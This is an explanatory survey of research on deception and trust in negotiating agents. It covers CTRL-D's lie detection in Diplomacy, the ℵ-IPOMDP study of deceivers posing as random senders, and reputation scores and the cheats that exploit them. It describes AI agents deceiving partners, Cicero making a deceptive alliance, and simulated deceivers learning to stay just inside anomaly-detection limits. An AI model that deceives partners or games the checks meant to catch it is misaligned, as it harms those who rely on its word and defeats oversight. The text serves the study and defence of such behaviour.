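Bait is what the recipient gains by following the proposal if the sender keeps its promise. Switch is what a recipient who follows the proposal loses if the sender breaks the promise. Edge is what a sender who breaks the promise gains because the recipient followed.

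In the border example, suppose Green promises to support Red if Red marches its units away. The table gives each player's percentage chance of winning. Red's figures are the same as before, and Green's are new.

| | Green supports, as promised | Green attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Red marches, as asked | Red 30, Green 26 | Red 2, Green 35 |
| Red guards the border | Red 16, Green 20 | Red 12, Green 22 |

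Bait is 30 − 16 = 14, so the offer is attractive. Switch is 30 − 2 = 28, so a betrayal would hurt Red badly. Edge is 35 − 22 = 13, so Green could profit from Red's trust.

*Should I Trust You?* gives an example in which Austria asks its ally Italy to support an Austrian unit in Serbia against Turkey. Austria actually wants to take Trieste, where Italy has the unit that would give the support. On Cicero's scale, where the average player gets about 0.14, Italy hopes to gain 0.054 from the deal (Bait) but would lose nearly twice as much, 0.102, if Austria betrayed it (Switch). Austria would gain only 0.011 from Italy's help (Edge).

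### From a message to a warning

CTRL-D has to find the offer in a message in ordinary English before it can calculate anything. A parser converts the message into *Abstract Meaning Representation*, a graph that records who does what to whom, and a program turns the graph into orders for units on the board.

Parsing messages into intended moves is hard because players leave much unsaid. For their study of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators mark up 8,878 utterances from *Diplomacy* games. About half contained no intended move, and only 598 contained all the information needed. Most of the others left out something the recipient could work out from the board, such as where a unit was. Training the parser on these examples raised its accuracy score from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100, with some of the gain coming from information about who was writing to whom.

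Once CTRL-D has the proposal, it uses Cicero's policy to sample the action the recipient would otherwise have played, then calculates Bait, Switch and Edge. The language model BERT converts the message's wording into a list of numbers. A small neural network uses this list and the three values to estimate the probability that the message is a lie.

The network learned from twelve games that Peskov and colleagues collected in 2020. Players in those games marked each message they sent as true or false and each message they received as believable or suspicious. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. A rough keyword sort classed 286 of the lies as being about moves on the board, and others as false excuses or false claims of friendship. More than half fitted no category.

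The training set had 344 messages in which experts had annotated the negotiations by hand and 1,500 more that the parser had processed. The hand-annotated messages included 59 lies but only 28 proposals. The researchers tested CTRL-D on another 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies.

### Results on human lies

*Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really are lies. *Recall* is the share of all lies that the method flags.

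| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparison with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Peskov and colleagues' neural network (an LSTM) | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Players' own suspicions | 0.252 | 0.203 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. That precision is far higher than the players', but with only 20 flags, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to almost 1.

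The Llama baselines used a small language model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of what current models could do. For direct judgment, the researchers gave Llama the board, the messages and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender, and asked whether the sender was being deceptive. It flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 true ones. It tended to treat any difference between a message and the predicted orders as a sign of lying, though a player usually has several reasonable moves. In the other version, Llama compared each predicted order with the conversation, and the method raised an alarm if at least as many orders conflicted with the conversation as agreed with it. This version caught only about five lies.

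### Why flagging half the messages is useless

Suppose 50 messages in 1,000 are lies. A detector that flags 500 messages can't have a precision above 10%, even if it catches every lie, because at least 450 of its alarms must be false. More generally, if a share $b$ of messages are lies and the detector flags a share $r$ of the lies and a share $f$ of the true messages, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

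With $b$ at 5% and $r$ at 0.55, half the alarms will be correct only if the detector flags fewer than 3% of true messages. Llama flagged about 45% of them. (Plain accuracy hides the problem, since a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.)

An alarm is useful to a negotiator only if it moves the compliance estimate $p$ across the acceptance threshold. With the table's figures for Green's offer, Red should march only if $p$ is above 5/12, or about 0.42. Suppose, for simplicity, that every lie is a promise the sender will break, and that lies are as common as in the test sample. Red starts with $p$ at 0.92. An alarm from Llama lowers it to about 0.905, so Red still marches. An alarm from CTRL-D lowers it to 0.05, so Red stays at home. If CTRL-D raises no alarm, $p$ rises only to 0.94, because CTRL-D misses most lies.

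Lies are more common in some settings than in others. *PU-Lie* (2025), which trains another detector on the same twelve games, reports that about 4.5% of messages are lies and designs its method around that scarcity. But in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of a conquest game with negotiation, people followed through on only 65.4% of their deals, and the AI agents used as a reference followed through on 70.2%. These are shares of deals, whereas the *Diplomacy* figures are shares of all messages, many of which contain no promise. A negotiator deciding whether to accept a deal needs the rate for deals. That rate also varies from game to game, as *When Agents Lie* found for language models, so a detector tuned to one setting may have the wrong base rate in another.

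Llama's flags would still be unreliable if lies were more common, however. It flags 55% of lies and 45% of true messages, so it barely distinguishes between them. If 35% of offers were false and these rates stayed the same, about 39% of the offers it flagged would be false, which is hardly better than picking offers at random.

The researchers also ran the methods on messages from Meta's collection of 40,000 online games, which have no lie labels. Reviewers checked the flagged messages against the orders players then gave. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727. The Llama version that compared orders one by one flagged 6.6% with a precision of 0.282, and direct judgment flagged too many to check. If those precisions hold for all the flagged messages, CTRL-D found broken promises in about 1.0% of messages, while the Llama comparison found them in about 1.9% but raised more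 than ten times as many false alarms.

### Exposure is not intent

A large Switch means that Red would be hurt if Green lied. It isn't evidence that Green is lying, because allies who work closely together routinely make themselves vulnerable to each other. Any offer that requires a player to leave a friendly border unguarded, for example, will have a large Switch.

Edge doesn't settle whether Green will keep its word either. Suppose Green's chance of winning when Red marches and Green supports it is 40% instead of 26%. Attacking would now lower Green's chance of winning by five points, so Green has a good reason to keep its word. But Bait, Switch and Edge are still 14, 28 and 13, because none of their formulas includes that number. Edge measures how much Green gains from Red's cooperation if Green is treacherous. It doesn't measure Green's temptation, which is how much Green gains by breaking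 its word instead of keeping it. Temptation is 9 in the original table and −5 in the changed one. Cicero's forecasts take it into account, and CTRL-D could calculate it from the same value function.

The formulas also leave out Red's result if it guards the border and Green attacks, which is 12% in the table. If that figure were 2%, Red would lose nothing by marching, since Green's attack would be equally damaging either way, but Switch would still be 28. Switch also depends on which betrayal one considers. *Should I Trust You?* defines the betrayal only as an alternative that the sender might play, and a devastating but unlikely attack gives a much larger Switch than a probable, minor one.

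CTRL-D's only false alarm in the test shows that a player can have an opportunity to betray another without intending to. Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

Bait, Switch and Edge do poorly by themselves. A rule that flagged a message when all three values exceeded set thresholds had a precision of 0.140, and a weighted sum of them reached 0.250. When Llama was given the values, it flagged even more messages, and its precision was 0.081, about the same as random flagging. So most of CTRL-D's precision must come from the wording of the message or from combining the wording with the values. The researchers did not report results for a classifier trained on wording alone, so it is uncertain how much the values contribute.

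### Lies that contain no move

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 had no parsed proposal, so the value function had nothing to compare. The parser made mistakes in the other 20. Correcting these by hand let CTRL-D catch five more lies, raising recall from 0.238 to 0.300. When the researchers tested only messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall was 0.413 and precision 0.868.

Vague promises are a serious gap in this check because players often begin an alliance with one. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded a game in which Cicero, playing Turkey, suggested an alliance to the human playing Italy. Italy agreed to work with Turkey against Austria as long as Turkey didn't build too many fleets. The agreement was deceptive, but it named no order that anyone could check.

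Betrayals planned over several turns are even harder to detect. A player may keep a series of small promises to win a partner's trust before breaking a large one. Each small promise is true when the player makes it, and CTRL-D checks only whether the sender might break the current promise on the current turn. The whole conversation may contain better clues. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) examined 145,000 messages from 249 *Diplomacy* games and found that players' language changes before a betrayal. CTRL-D judges messages one at a time, so it is ill-suited to detecting such a change.

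A player can promise support sincerely and later change its mind, which hurts the partner as much as a lie would. How often this happens depends on the agent. The language models in *When Agents Lie* wrote private plans before making commitments, and where they broke the most commitments, over 90% of the breaches were already in those plans. Cicero, however, can break a promise because it has replanned since making it.

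### High precision from a search for recall

An earlier version of *Should I Trust You?* stated that the goal was to maximise recall. That makes sense for a warning system, because a player can dismiss an unnecessary warning after a moment's thought but can lose a supply centre to a missed lie. The published version drops the statement but still describes the approach as "recall-oriented". Yet CTRL-D misses three lies out of four, and its strength is precision, although the researchers set out to maximise recall.

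A variant that replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type, came closer to the original goal. It raised recall to 0.413 but lowered precision to 0.767. On the test sample, that means catching about 14 more lies and raising about nine more false alarms. This seems worthwhile if an alarm only makes the player look at the offer again. An agent that automatically refused every flagged offer would have more reason to prefer the BERT version, because each false alarm could make it reject a good deal.

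The researchers have not yet tested whether the warnings help people during a game. Players might learn to ignore them, or take the absence of a warning as proof of honesty. A liar who knows that its partner uses CTRL-D can also adapt by promising friendship instead of a specific move, which leaves nothing for the value function to check.

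## Facing a partner who reasons one step further: the repeated ultimatum game

CTRL-D looks for deception in what a partner says. A partner can also mislead an agent by what it does, if it knows how the agent draws conclusions from behaviour. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study this problem in a game without any messages. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph.)

In the *ultimatum game*, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it. Both keep their shares if the receiver accepts and get nothing if it refuses. In a single round, a receiver who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. In the study, the same two players meet for twelve rounds, with offers in steps of 0.1, so a refusal can earn the receiver more overall if it leads the sender to offer more next time.

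Nobody makes promises in this game, and each accepted split takes effect at once, so compliance is certain. The receiver still has to estimate its no-deal value, which depends on how the sender will react to a refusal. The sender can distort that estimate by how it behaves. A partner can mislead an agent that estimates compliance from past conduct in the same way.

### Depth of mentalising

*Depth of mentalising* measures how many layers of beliefs about beliefs an agent can handle. An agent of depth −1 does not model other minds and treats what others do as part of its surroundings. An agent of any higher depth $k$ assumes that its partner has depth $k-1$. At depth 0, the agent tries to infer what its partner wants. At depth 1, it also models what its partner believes about it. Designers choose the depth of such agents, but researchers have to measure it in language models.

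The study models its agents using the *interactive partially observable Markov decision process*, or IPOMDP. In the non-interactive version, an agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them with new evidence, and plans accordingly. In the interactive version, the hidden state also includes the other agent's *type*, meaning its preferences and beliefs. Those beliefs may concern the first agent's type, and so on down to depth −1.

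The receiver in the ultimatum game has depth 0 and knows of three types of sender. A *random* sender makes each of the eleven possible offers equally often. The other two types haggle. They start with a low offer, raise it after a refusal, and never raise it after an acceptance. One haggler insists on keeping at least 0.1 of the unit and the other at least 0.5.

The receiver's best reply depends on which type of sender it faces. Suppose a haggler offers 0.1 with ten rounds to go. If the receiver accepts, it will get 0.1 in every round, for a total of 1. If it refuses, it loses 0.1 now but can get at least 0.2 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of at least 1.8. But refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept any offer it makes.

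When the sender really was a haggler, the receiver soon recognised the type and refused offers until the sender would go no higher. An agent with a simple model of what its partner wants can therefore exploit a partner that has no model of others. Alon and colleagues count this as deception too, but that stretches the word, because a sender of depth −1 has no beliefs to falsify.

### Inferring the sender's type

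The receiver infers the sender's type by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a type that was more likely than the others to make the observed offer. Suppose the receiver starts by giving each type a probability of one third. Suppose also that hagglers choose as randomly as the receiver does in the study, so that each offer open to them is about 2.7 times as likely as the next higher one. A haggler's first offer then has a 63% chance of being 0.1 and a 1.2% chance of being 0.5. A random sender makes each of these offers with a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%.

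If the first offer is 0.1, the probability that the sender is random falls from 33% to 7%. If the first offer is 0.5, it rises:

$$\Pr(\text{random}\mid 0.5)=\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.0909}{\tfrac13\times 0.0909+\tfrac23\times 0.0116}\approx 0.80.$$

This inference is sound as long as the sender really is one of the three types.

### Posing as a random sender

A sender of depth 1 can run the receiver's calculation and choose offers based on the beliefs they will produce. It wants the receiver to think the sender is random, because the receiver would then accept every offer. The following invented game uses the rules and probabilities above.

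| Round | Offer | Reply | Probability of the offer from a random sender | From a haggler | Receiver's belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | accepts | 9.1% | 1.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | refuses | 9.1% | 23.4% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.1 | accepts | 9.1% | 0% | 100% |

After the generous first offer of 0.5, the receiver thinks the sender is unlikely to be a haggler. It becomes less sure in the second round, when the sender offers 0.2, because a haggler might well try that after an accepted 0.5. The receiver refuses, since a haggler would then have to offer more than 0.2. The sender offers 0.1 instead. No haggler would do that, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and that refusing is pointless. Under Bayes' rule, a type whose probability has reached zero stays at zero, so the receiver goes on accepting 0.1 for the remaining nine rounds. It ends with 1.5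 and the sender with 9.5.

The simulated senders followed a similar plan, making a fairly high first offer and then lowering it sharply. Throughout the twelve rounds, the receiver considered a random sender the most likely type. On average, a sender willing to settle for 0.1 of each unit kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and a sender that insisted on half kept 70% more.

The disguise works well because a random sender could produce any sequence of offers. Alon and colleagues argue that other disguises would also work, as long as the victim treats the pretended type better than the real one.

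In this study, a policy is deceptive if it meets four conditions. It must earn the deceiver at least as much as any other policy, make a false type look at least as likely as the true one, and lead the victim to act against its own interests. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim. That last condition rules out deception between equals by definition, so the study can't show that deceiving somebody takes greater depth. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) point out in *Negotiating with other minds* that simple learners can deceive too, because an agent may repeat a misleading action merely because it was rewarded before.

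### Why the receiver never suspects a deeper sender

The receiver's mistake follows from the way it represents other agents. The argument has four premises.

1. An agent of depth $k$ plans with a list of possible partners, all of depth $k-1$.
2. A partner of depth $k+1$ has a model of an agent of depth $k$, including that agent's list.
3. To add this partner to its list, the agent would need a list that describes a mind that contains the same list. An agent that could model a partner of depth $k+1$ would, by definition, have depth $k+2$.
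4. Bayes' rule divides probability among the types on the list and gives none to a type that is missing from it.

No evidence can therefore convince the agent that its partner reasons more deeply than the types it has listed. It will settle on whichever listed type fits the behaviour best, even if the fit is poor. Giving the agent another layer raises this limit by one layer but does not remove it. Standard equilibrium theory avoids the problem by assuming common knowledge, which amounts to unlimited layers, but an agent that computes its layers one by one has to stop at some depth.

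The argument applies only to agents that reason in this way, and it concerns the deceiver's reasoning rather than its behaviour. A designer could expand the receiver's list to include a mindless sender that starts high and then drops, which a receiver of depth 0 could learn to recognise. A deeper sender could then look for another disguise. The argument also doesn't prove that a deeper partner will do harm, since such a partner may have no reason to.

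It also lets the receiver notice that something is wrong. Bayes' rule compares the listed types with each other, but an agent can separately check whether even the best of them plausibly explains what it has seen.

### Testing whether any known type fits

The remedy is to add that question to the agent's planning. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes two tests that the receiver applies to each type after every round.

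One test checks whether the pattern of offers is typical. The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from the type in question and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The real offers fail the test if they shrink much more or much less than the simulated ones, with limits set by a parameter $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the amount the real sequence shrinks must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated amounts. At the stricter setting of $\delta = 0.3$, it must fall between the 30th and 70th.

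The other test applies the same kind of limits, set by $\omega$, to the money the receiver has earned so far. In the invented game, the receiver believes its partner is random. Twelve accepted offers from a random sender would bring it 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. It earned 1.5, about four standard deviations below that average. The nine repeats of 0.1 would also compress better than a random sender's offers should.

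If a type fails either test in any round, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it concludes that it cannot model its partner and stops using its beliefs to plan. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every remaining offer. Game theorists call this response a *grim trigger*, and it hurts both players.

An alarm earns the receiver more only if the sender foresees the refusals it would trigger and makes better offers to avoid them. If the offers in the invented game had stayed the same, refusing after the fourth round would only have lost the receiver eight offers of 0.1, or 0.8 in total. A sender of depth 1, unlike the Conditional Deviators in *Diplomacy*, can foresee the refusals and adjust because it simulates the receiver, including the receiver's tests.

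### Fairer splits, but sometimes less money

With $\delta$ at 0.1 and $\omega$ at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's earnings within the limits.

A lower ratio does not necessarily mean that the receiver earned more. If the sender's total fell from 9 to 3.6 and the receiver's from 3 to 2, the ratio would fall by 40% even though the receiver earned a third less. Alon and colleagues tried five values of each setting and found that the receiver's average earnings ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round. Against the sender willing to keep as little as 0.1, the receiver earned about as much under some settings as it did without the tests, but less than half as much under others.

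The sender that insisted on keeping half took part only when the tests were lenient. This is probably because a random sender gives away half its money on average, so imitating one convincingly leaves this sender with no profit. The researchers describe its withdrawal as successful deterrence, but it was also a lost deal, since both sides would have gained from, say, a 60–40 split.

### A zero-sum game with a safe option

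The defence does better in the study's other game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, which then applies for twelve rounds. In each round, the row player chooses Top or Bottom while the column player chooses Left, Middle or Right. These are the row player's winnings, which the column player loses:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
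| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The column player never knows which table applies, but the row player sometimes does. The players see each other's choices after every round but learn their winnings only at the end.

Suppose Table 1 applies and the row player knows it. A row player of depth −1 expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays Top, which has an expected payoff of $(4+0+2)/3 = 2$, compared with $(4+0-2)/3 = 2/3$ for Bottom. A column player of depth 0 infers that Table 1 applies and chooses Middle, so both get 0.

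A row player of depth 1 opens with Bottom instead. The column player takes this as a sign that they are playing Table 2, so it chooses Left and loses 4 points. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points, close to the 8-point gap when one player gains 4 and the other loses 4.

A column player of depth 2 expects this bluff. It takes Bottom as a sign of Table 1 and chooses Right, winning 2 points a round. The row player cannot represent a partner that recognizes the bluff, so it attributes the column player's surprising choices to chance and keeps bluffing.

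When the researchers gave the row player the ℵ tests, it detected that the column player's choices were not typical of any column player it knew. Only the test for patterns could reveal this, because the winnings were hidden. The row player then switched to the *minimax* policy, which chooses the row with the best guaranteed result. Top guarantees 0 and Bottom only −2, so it played Top. The column player's best reply was Middle, and both players got 0.

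So the row player stopped losing 2 points a round without needing to understand how the column player had beaten it. The receiver in the ultimatum game has no equally good fallback, because refusing an offer loses money that the two players could have shared.

### False alarms and careful deceivers

Strict tests also reject senders who really are random. With $\omega$ at 0.3, the receiver's earnings must fall within the middle 40% of simulated totals, so more than half of random senders would fail the test in any given round. A single failure is permanent, and a random sender does not change its offers when the receiver refuses them. In the simulations, strict settings led receivers to reject random senders and lose most of what they could have earned. A false alarm after the first round forfeits eleven offers worth 0.5 each on average, or 5.5 in total, far more than the 0.8 lost by refusing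 the deceiver in the invented game.

Unexpected generosity can also set off an alarm, because the test of earnings has both an upper and a lower limit. Alon and colleagues note that a designer could remove the upper limit, but that generosity may be a ruse that ends in a late betrayal. False alarms may also come from a slightly wrong model of an honest partner, or from a partner who reasons fewer steps ahead than expected. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response to weak evidence. If the players could communicate, the receiver could also give a warning first.

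Lenient tests let the deceiver depart further from random behaviour. The researchers assumed that the sender knew exactly how the tests worked, and it learned to stay just inside the limits for as long as that was profitable. When only unprofitable offers would pass, it made an offer that failed the tests and let the game end. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Still, to pass as random, the sender has to give away nearly as much as a random sender would. No single setting of the tests was best against both kinds of deceiver and a truly random sender, so a designer needs some idea of how common each is.

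Giving the agent more depth instead can make it too suspicious. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) models buyers who hide what they want by making their choices less informative. Suspicious sellers respond by reinterpreting the buyers' signals or ignoring them, and a seller that ignores signals cannot learn from an honest buyer either. In *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon (2026) reports that too much theory of mind leads to something like paranoia, in which an agent sees hidden intentions that aren't there. Alon told AIhub in an interview that this trait can be very useful among deceivers but very harmful in friendly surroundings. The ℵ tests are meant to protect an agent without giving it more depth.

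### Whether deeper reasoning leads to better deals

Reasoning about other minds can also help agents who are not trying to deceive or catch each other. De Weerd and colleagues tested this in Colored Trails, a board game with coloured chips much like the one in Wyse and colleagues' contract experiment. Two agents took turns proposing exchanges of chips without knowing each other's goals. Accepted exchanges took effect at once, so the results apply to predicting what a partner wants and will accept, but not to predicting whether it will comply.

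The study uses *orders* of theory of mind, which do not exactly match the depths above. A zero-order agent learns which offers its partner accepts, without considering why. A first-order agent also works out the partner's likely goal and predicts its reply. A second-order agent considers that its partner may be doing the same, so it can choose offers that reveal or disguise its own goal.

Two zero-order agents could gain more than 400 points between them when both adapted to each other's offers at a moderate speed. But each could usually gain by adapting more slowly than the other, and the negotiation failed if neither adapted at all. A first-order agent prevented this failure, but a stubborn zero-order partner then took most of the gains. Against a first-order partner, a second-order agent usually came out ahead, while two second-order agents shared the gains about equally. Second-order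 agents did well even when they misjudged how fast their partner adapted.

The researchers also had 27 students play 24 games each, eight against each order of agent. On average, the students outscored zero-order agents by 60 points, but first-order agents, which had done poorly against stubborn programs, outscored the students by 50. The students' scores did not differ significantly from those of second-order agents. Their offers looked more like second-order reasoning when they faced a second-order agent, although nobody had told them that their opponents differed in ability.

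An agent gains less from such reasoning when it can learn more without it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, had two agents compete to trade with a third, the responder, which took the better offer. After 1,000 practice games on the same board with the same goals, a zero-order agent gained 14.8 points from negotiating with the responder and a first-order agent gained 16.8, both against a zero-order competitor. When every game had a new board and new goals, the zero-order agent gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22.0.

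The zero comes partly from the agent's starting assumption. Until it sees evidence otherwise, a zero-order agent believes that the responder will accept anything. It almost never saw the same board twice, so it kept asking for all the chips and getting none. A less optimistic starting assumption would probably have narrowed the gap.

When agents competed, the responder received some of the benefits of their deeper reasoning. On the unchanging board, replacing two zero-order competitors with two second-order ones raised the responder's average gain from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while the competitors' own gains fell from 15.0 to 14.4. Third-order reasoning still gave an agent an advantage over a competitor that also used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning gave no significant further advantage.

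## Trust scores from past dealings, and whether agents use them

An agent can also estimate $p$, the probability that a partner complies, without reasoning about the partner's mind, by keeping a trust score based on how often the partner has kept its word. Researchers have proposed many such scores, mostly for online markets. They are easy to compute, but they predict compliance poorly for deals unlike those in the record, and an agent with an accurate score may still not know how to use it.

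### From a record to a probability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that later work often builds on. Suppose a partner keeps each promise with the same unknown probability $x$. An agent that has never dealt with this partner treats every value of $x$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the partner then keeps $r$ promises and breaks $s$, the probability of exactly that record is $x^r(1-x)^s$. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now weight each value of $x$ in proportion to this quantity. The score is the average of $x$ under the new weights:

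$$p=\frac{\int_0^1 x\cdot x^r(1-x)^s\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^r(1-x)^s\,dx}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\int_0^1 x^a(1-x)^b\,dx = a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$ for whole numbers $a$ and $b$. (The name comes from the beta distribution, the family of curves to which these weights belong.)

In effect, the agent adds one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken promise to the record. A stranger scores 0.5, and a partner that has kept seven promises and broken one scores 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail designed the system for markets in which many buyers rate the same seller. A central service adds up all the ratings, and a buyer who is only half satisfied can add 0.5 to both the kept and broken counts.

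Partners change, so old evidence should count for less. Before adding a new result, the agent can multiply both counts by a *forgetting factor* $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. After a long run of kept promises, $r$ then approaches

$$1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.9$ this limit is 10, so the score cannot exceed 11/12, or about 0.917. With $\lambda=0$ only the latest deal counts, and the highest possible score is 2/3.

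### Four hundred kept promises

A partner that has kept 400 promises and broken none scores 401/402, or 0.998. In the border example, Red should march its units away only if $p$ is above 5/9, so it does. The table shows how the score would change if Green then began to cheat.

| | No forgetting | $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 400 kept promises | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| Score after one breach | 0.995 | 0.833 |
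| Breaches in a row before the score falls below 5/9 | 320 | 6 |

Forgetting makes the agent much quicker to respond, but neither version protects Red from the first breach.

The formula assumes that $x$ is the same for every deal, which is why ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the model static. Suppose instead that Green keeps its word unless a breach would raise its chance of winning by at least five points. In each of the first 400 deals, a breach would have gained it one or two points. Now Red offers to leave the border open, and a breach would gain Green nine points. Green's score is still 0.998, so Red marches, but Green is certain to attack. The Learned Deviator built up a record of this kind against Sanctioning Agents.

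People have used the same trick. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two had good ratings, which they had gained by first making honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

As one remedy, Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to evidence from valuable deals. For example, an agent could weight each past promise by its value as a fraction of the deal now on offer. Four hundred promises, each worth a thousandth of that deal, would then count as 0.4 of a promise, and the score would be 1.4/2.4, or 0.58, which is not much better than a stranger's. An honest partner that has only had small deals would get the same score, so the two sides would have to work up to a large deal through medium-sized ones. Another remedy is to keep separate scores for different kinds of obligation.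 More recent designs, such as TACTIC in the TradeWar simulation, keep a profile of each partner.

### Refused deals leave no evidence

Deal X pays 30 if the partner keeps its promise and nothing if it doesn't, while staying out pays 10, so X is worth signing only if $p$, the probability that the partner keeps its promise, is above 1/3. A stranger's score is 0.5, so the agent signs. Suppose the partner actually keeps 90% of its promises. There is still a 10% chance that it breaks the first one. If it does, its score falls to 1/3, X is no longer worth more than staying out, and the agent refuses it from then on.

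A refused deal adds nothing to either count, so the score stays at 1/3 however often the partner repeats its offer. The agent gives up an average of 17 each time it refuses. An agent that wrongly trusts a bad partner tends to correct its mistake, because it keeps dealing with that partner and soon sees more breaches. Over time, most of the remaining errors will therefore be cases of distrusting a reliable partner.

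Forgetting can help, but only if evidence fades with time. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, evidence fades only when new evidence arrives, so an agent that refuses every deal never forgets. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts the score for language models and makes evidence fade after every game, with or without new observations. Under this rule, with $\lambda=0.9$, the score of 1/3 would rise to 0.345 after one idle game, and the agent would try X again. A cheat can also exploit this rule by waiting until its partners have forgotten.

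The agent could also learn from deals that expose it to little risk. Red can sign the treaty, guard its border anyway and see whether Green attacks. But Green may respect a guarded border and still attack an open one, so this test gives only weak evidence about the deal Red wants, which would let it leave its border unguarded.

### Asking other agents

Even if one agent refuses to deal with a partner, others may have dealt with it and can report what happened. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) combines the beta score with a confidence level, the probability that the partner's true rate lies within a chosen distance of the score. If that distance is 0.1, a stranger scores 0.5 with 20% confidence, while a partner that has kept 100 promises and broken 100 scores 0.5 with more than 99% confidence. When confidence is too low, the agent asks others about their experience with the partner.

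These reporters may lie, so TRAVOS checks how the agent's own dealings turned out after the same reporter gave similar opinions in the past. If the outcomes differed from those opinions, it moves the new opinion towards the estimate an agent would make with no information. Teacy and colleagues tested this with 20 reporters and an agent that had no experience of its own. When half the reporters lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as a version of the beta system that discards unusual reports, and it improved as the agent got to know the reporters. When all of them lied, both systems did worse than an agent that gave every partner a trust score of 0.5.

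FIRE, another model from 2006, draws on more kinds of evidence. As Sarker and colleagues describe it, FIRE takes a weighted average of evidence from an agent's own dealings, the partner's role, witness reports, and certified references. Recent dealings count for more than old ones.

Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS assumes that obligations are similar in every deal and that behaviour doesn't change. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested what happens when sellers exploit assumptions like these. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, one cheated at random half the time, and one cheated according to a plan. Sellers charged the same price for the same product, and buyers always reported honestly. The table shows the profit of each type of cheat as a percentage of an honest seller's profit.

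| Type of cheat | Beta system | TRAVOS |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats at random half the time | 63% | 58% |
| Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | 126% | 225% |
| Always cheats, then opens a new account | 229% | 310% |

Both systems made random cheating unprofitable, which is the test designers usually set, but they failed against simple cheating plans that Kerr and Cohen had not tuned. TRAVOS did worse against sellers that cheated only on large sales, probably in part because a buyer confident in its own experience of a seller stops asking others and so misses their warnings. A long record of small honest sales produces that confidence. Opening a new account helps a cheat because a stranger's score of 0.5 is higher than a known cheat's.

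Kerr and Cohen's version of the beta system counted all sales equally, without the weights that Jøsang and Ismail had suggested. In another system they tested, each sale changed a seller's standing in proportion to the sale's value, and sellers that were honest only on small sales earned 35% as much as honest ones.

### An early *Diplomacy* player with a trust score

Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis (2015) describe DipBlue, a *Diplomacy* program that keeps a trust score for every opponent. The score starts at 1 and is not a probability. It falls when the opponent attacks or betrays DipBlue, and rises when the opponent keeps an agreement or is a neighbour and does not attack. High scores change more than low ones, so an attack by an ally lowers trust more than the same attack by an enemy.

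DipBlue multiplies the value of its options by these scores, which makes a trusted player's requests more attractive and attacks on that player less attractive. It also reassesses its agreements using its current scores when it moves, so a loss of trust can make it break an agreement as well as doubt that the other player will keep it.

DipBlue counts attacks as well as breaches, so it collects evidence even about players with whom it has no agreement. This avoids the problem of refused deals, but it confuses hostility with unreliability, because a player who attacks without having promised peace hasn't broken a promise.

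That confusion may have affected the test results. Ferreira and colleagues ran 70 games for each line-up. Against six copies of DumbBot, a program that doesn't negotiate, DipBlue's average finishing position was 4.63, where 1 is best and 4 is the middle. A simpler version without negotiation or trust scores averaged 4.3. Seventy games are too few to rule out chance, but Ferreira and colleagues suggest that lower trust made DipBlue more aggressive towards its neighbours, and DipBlue tended to do better when its enemies were far away.

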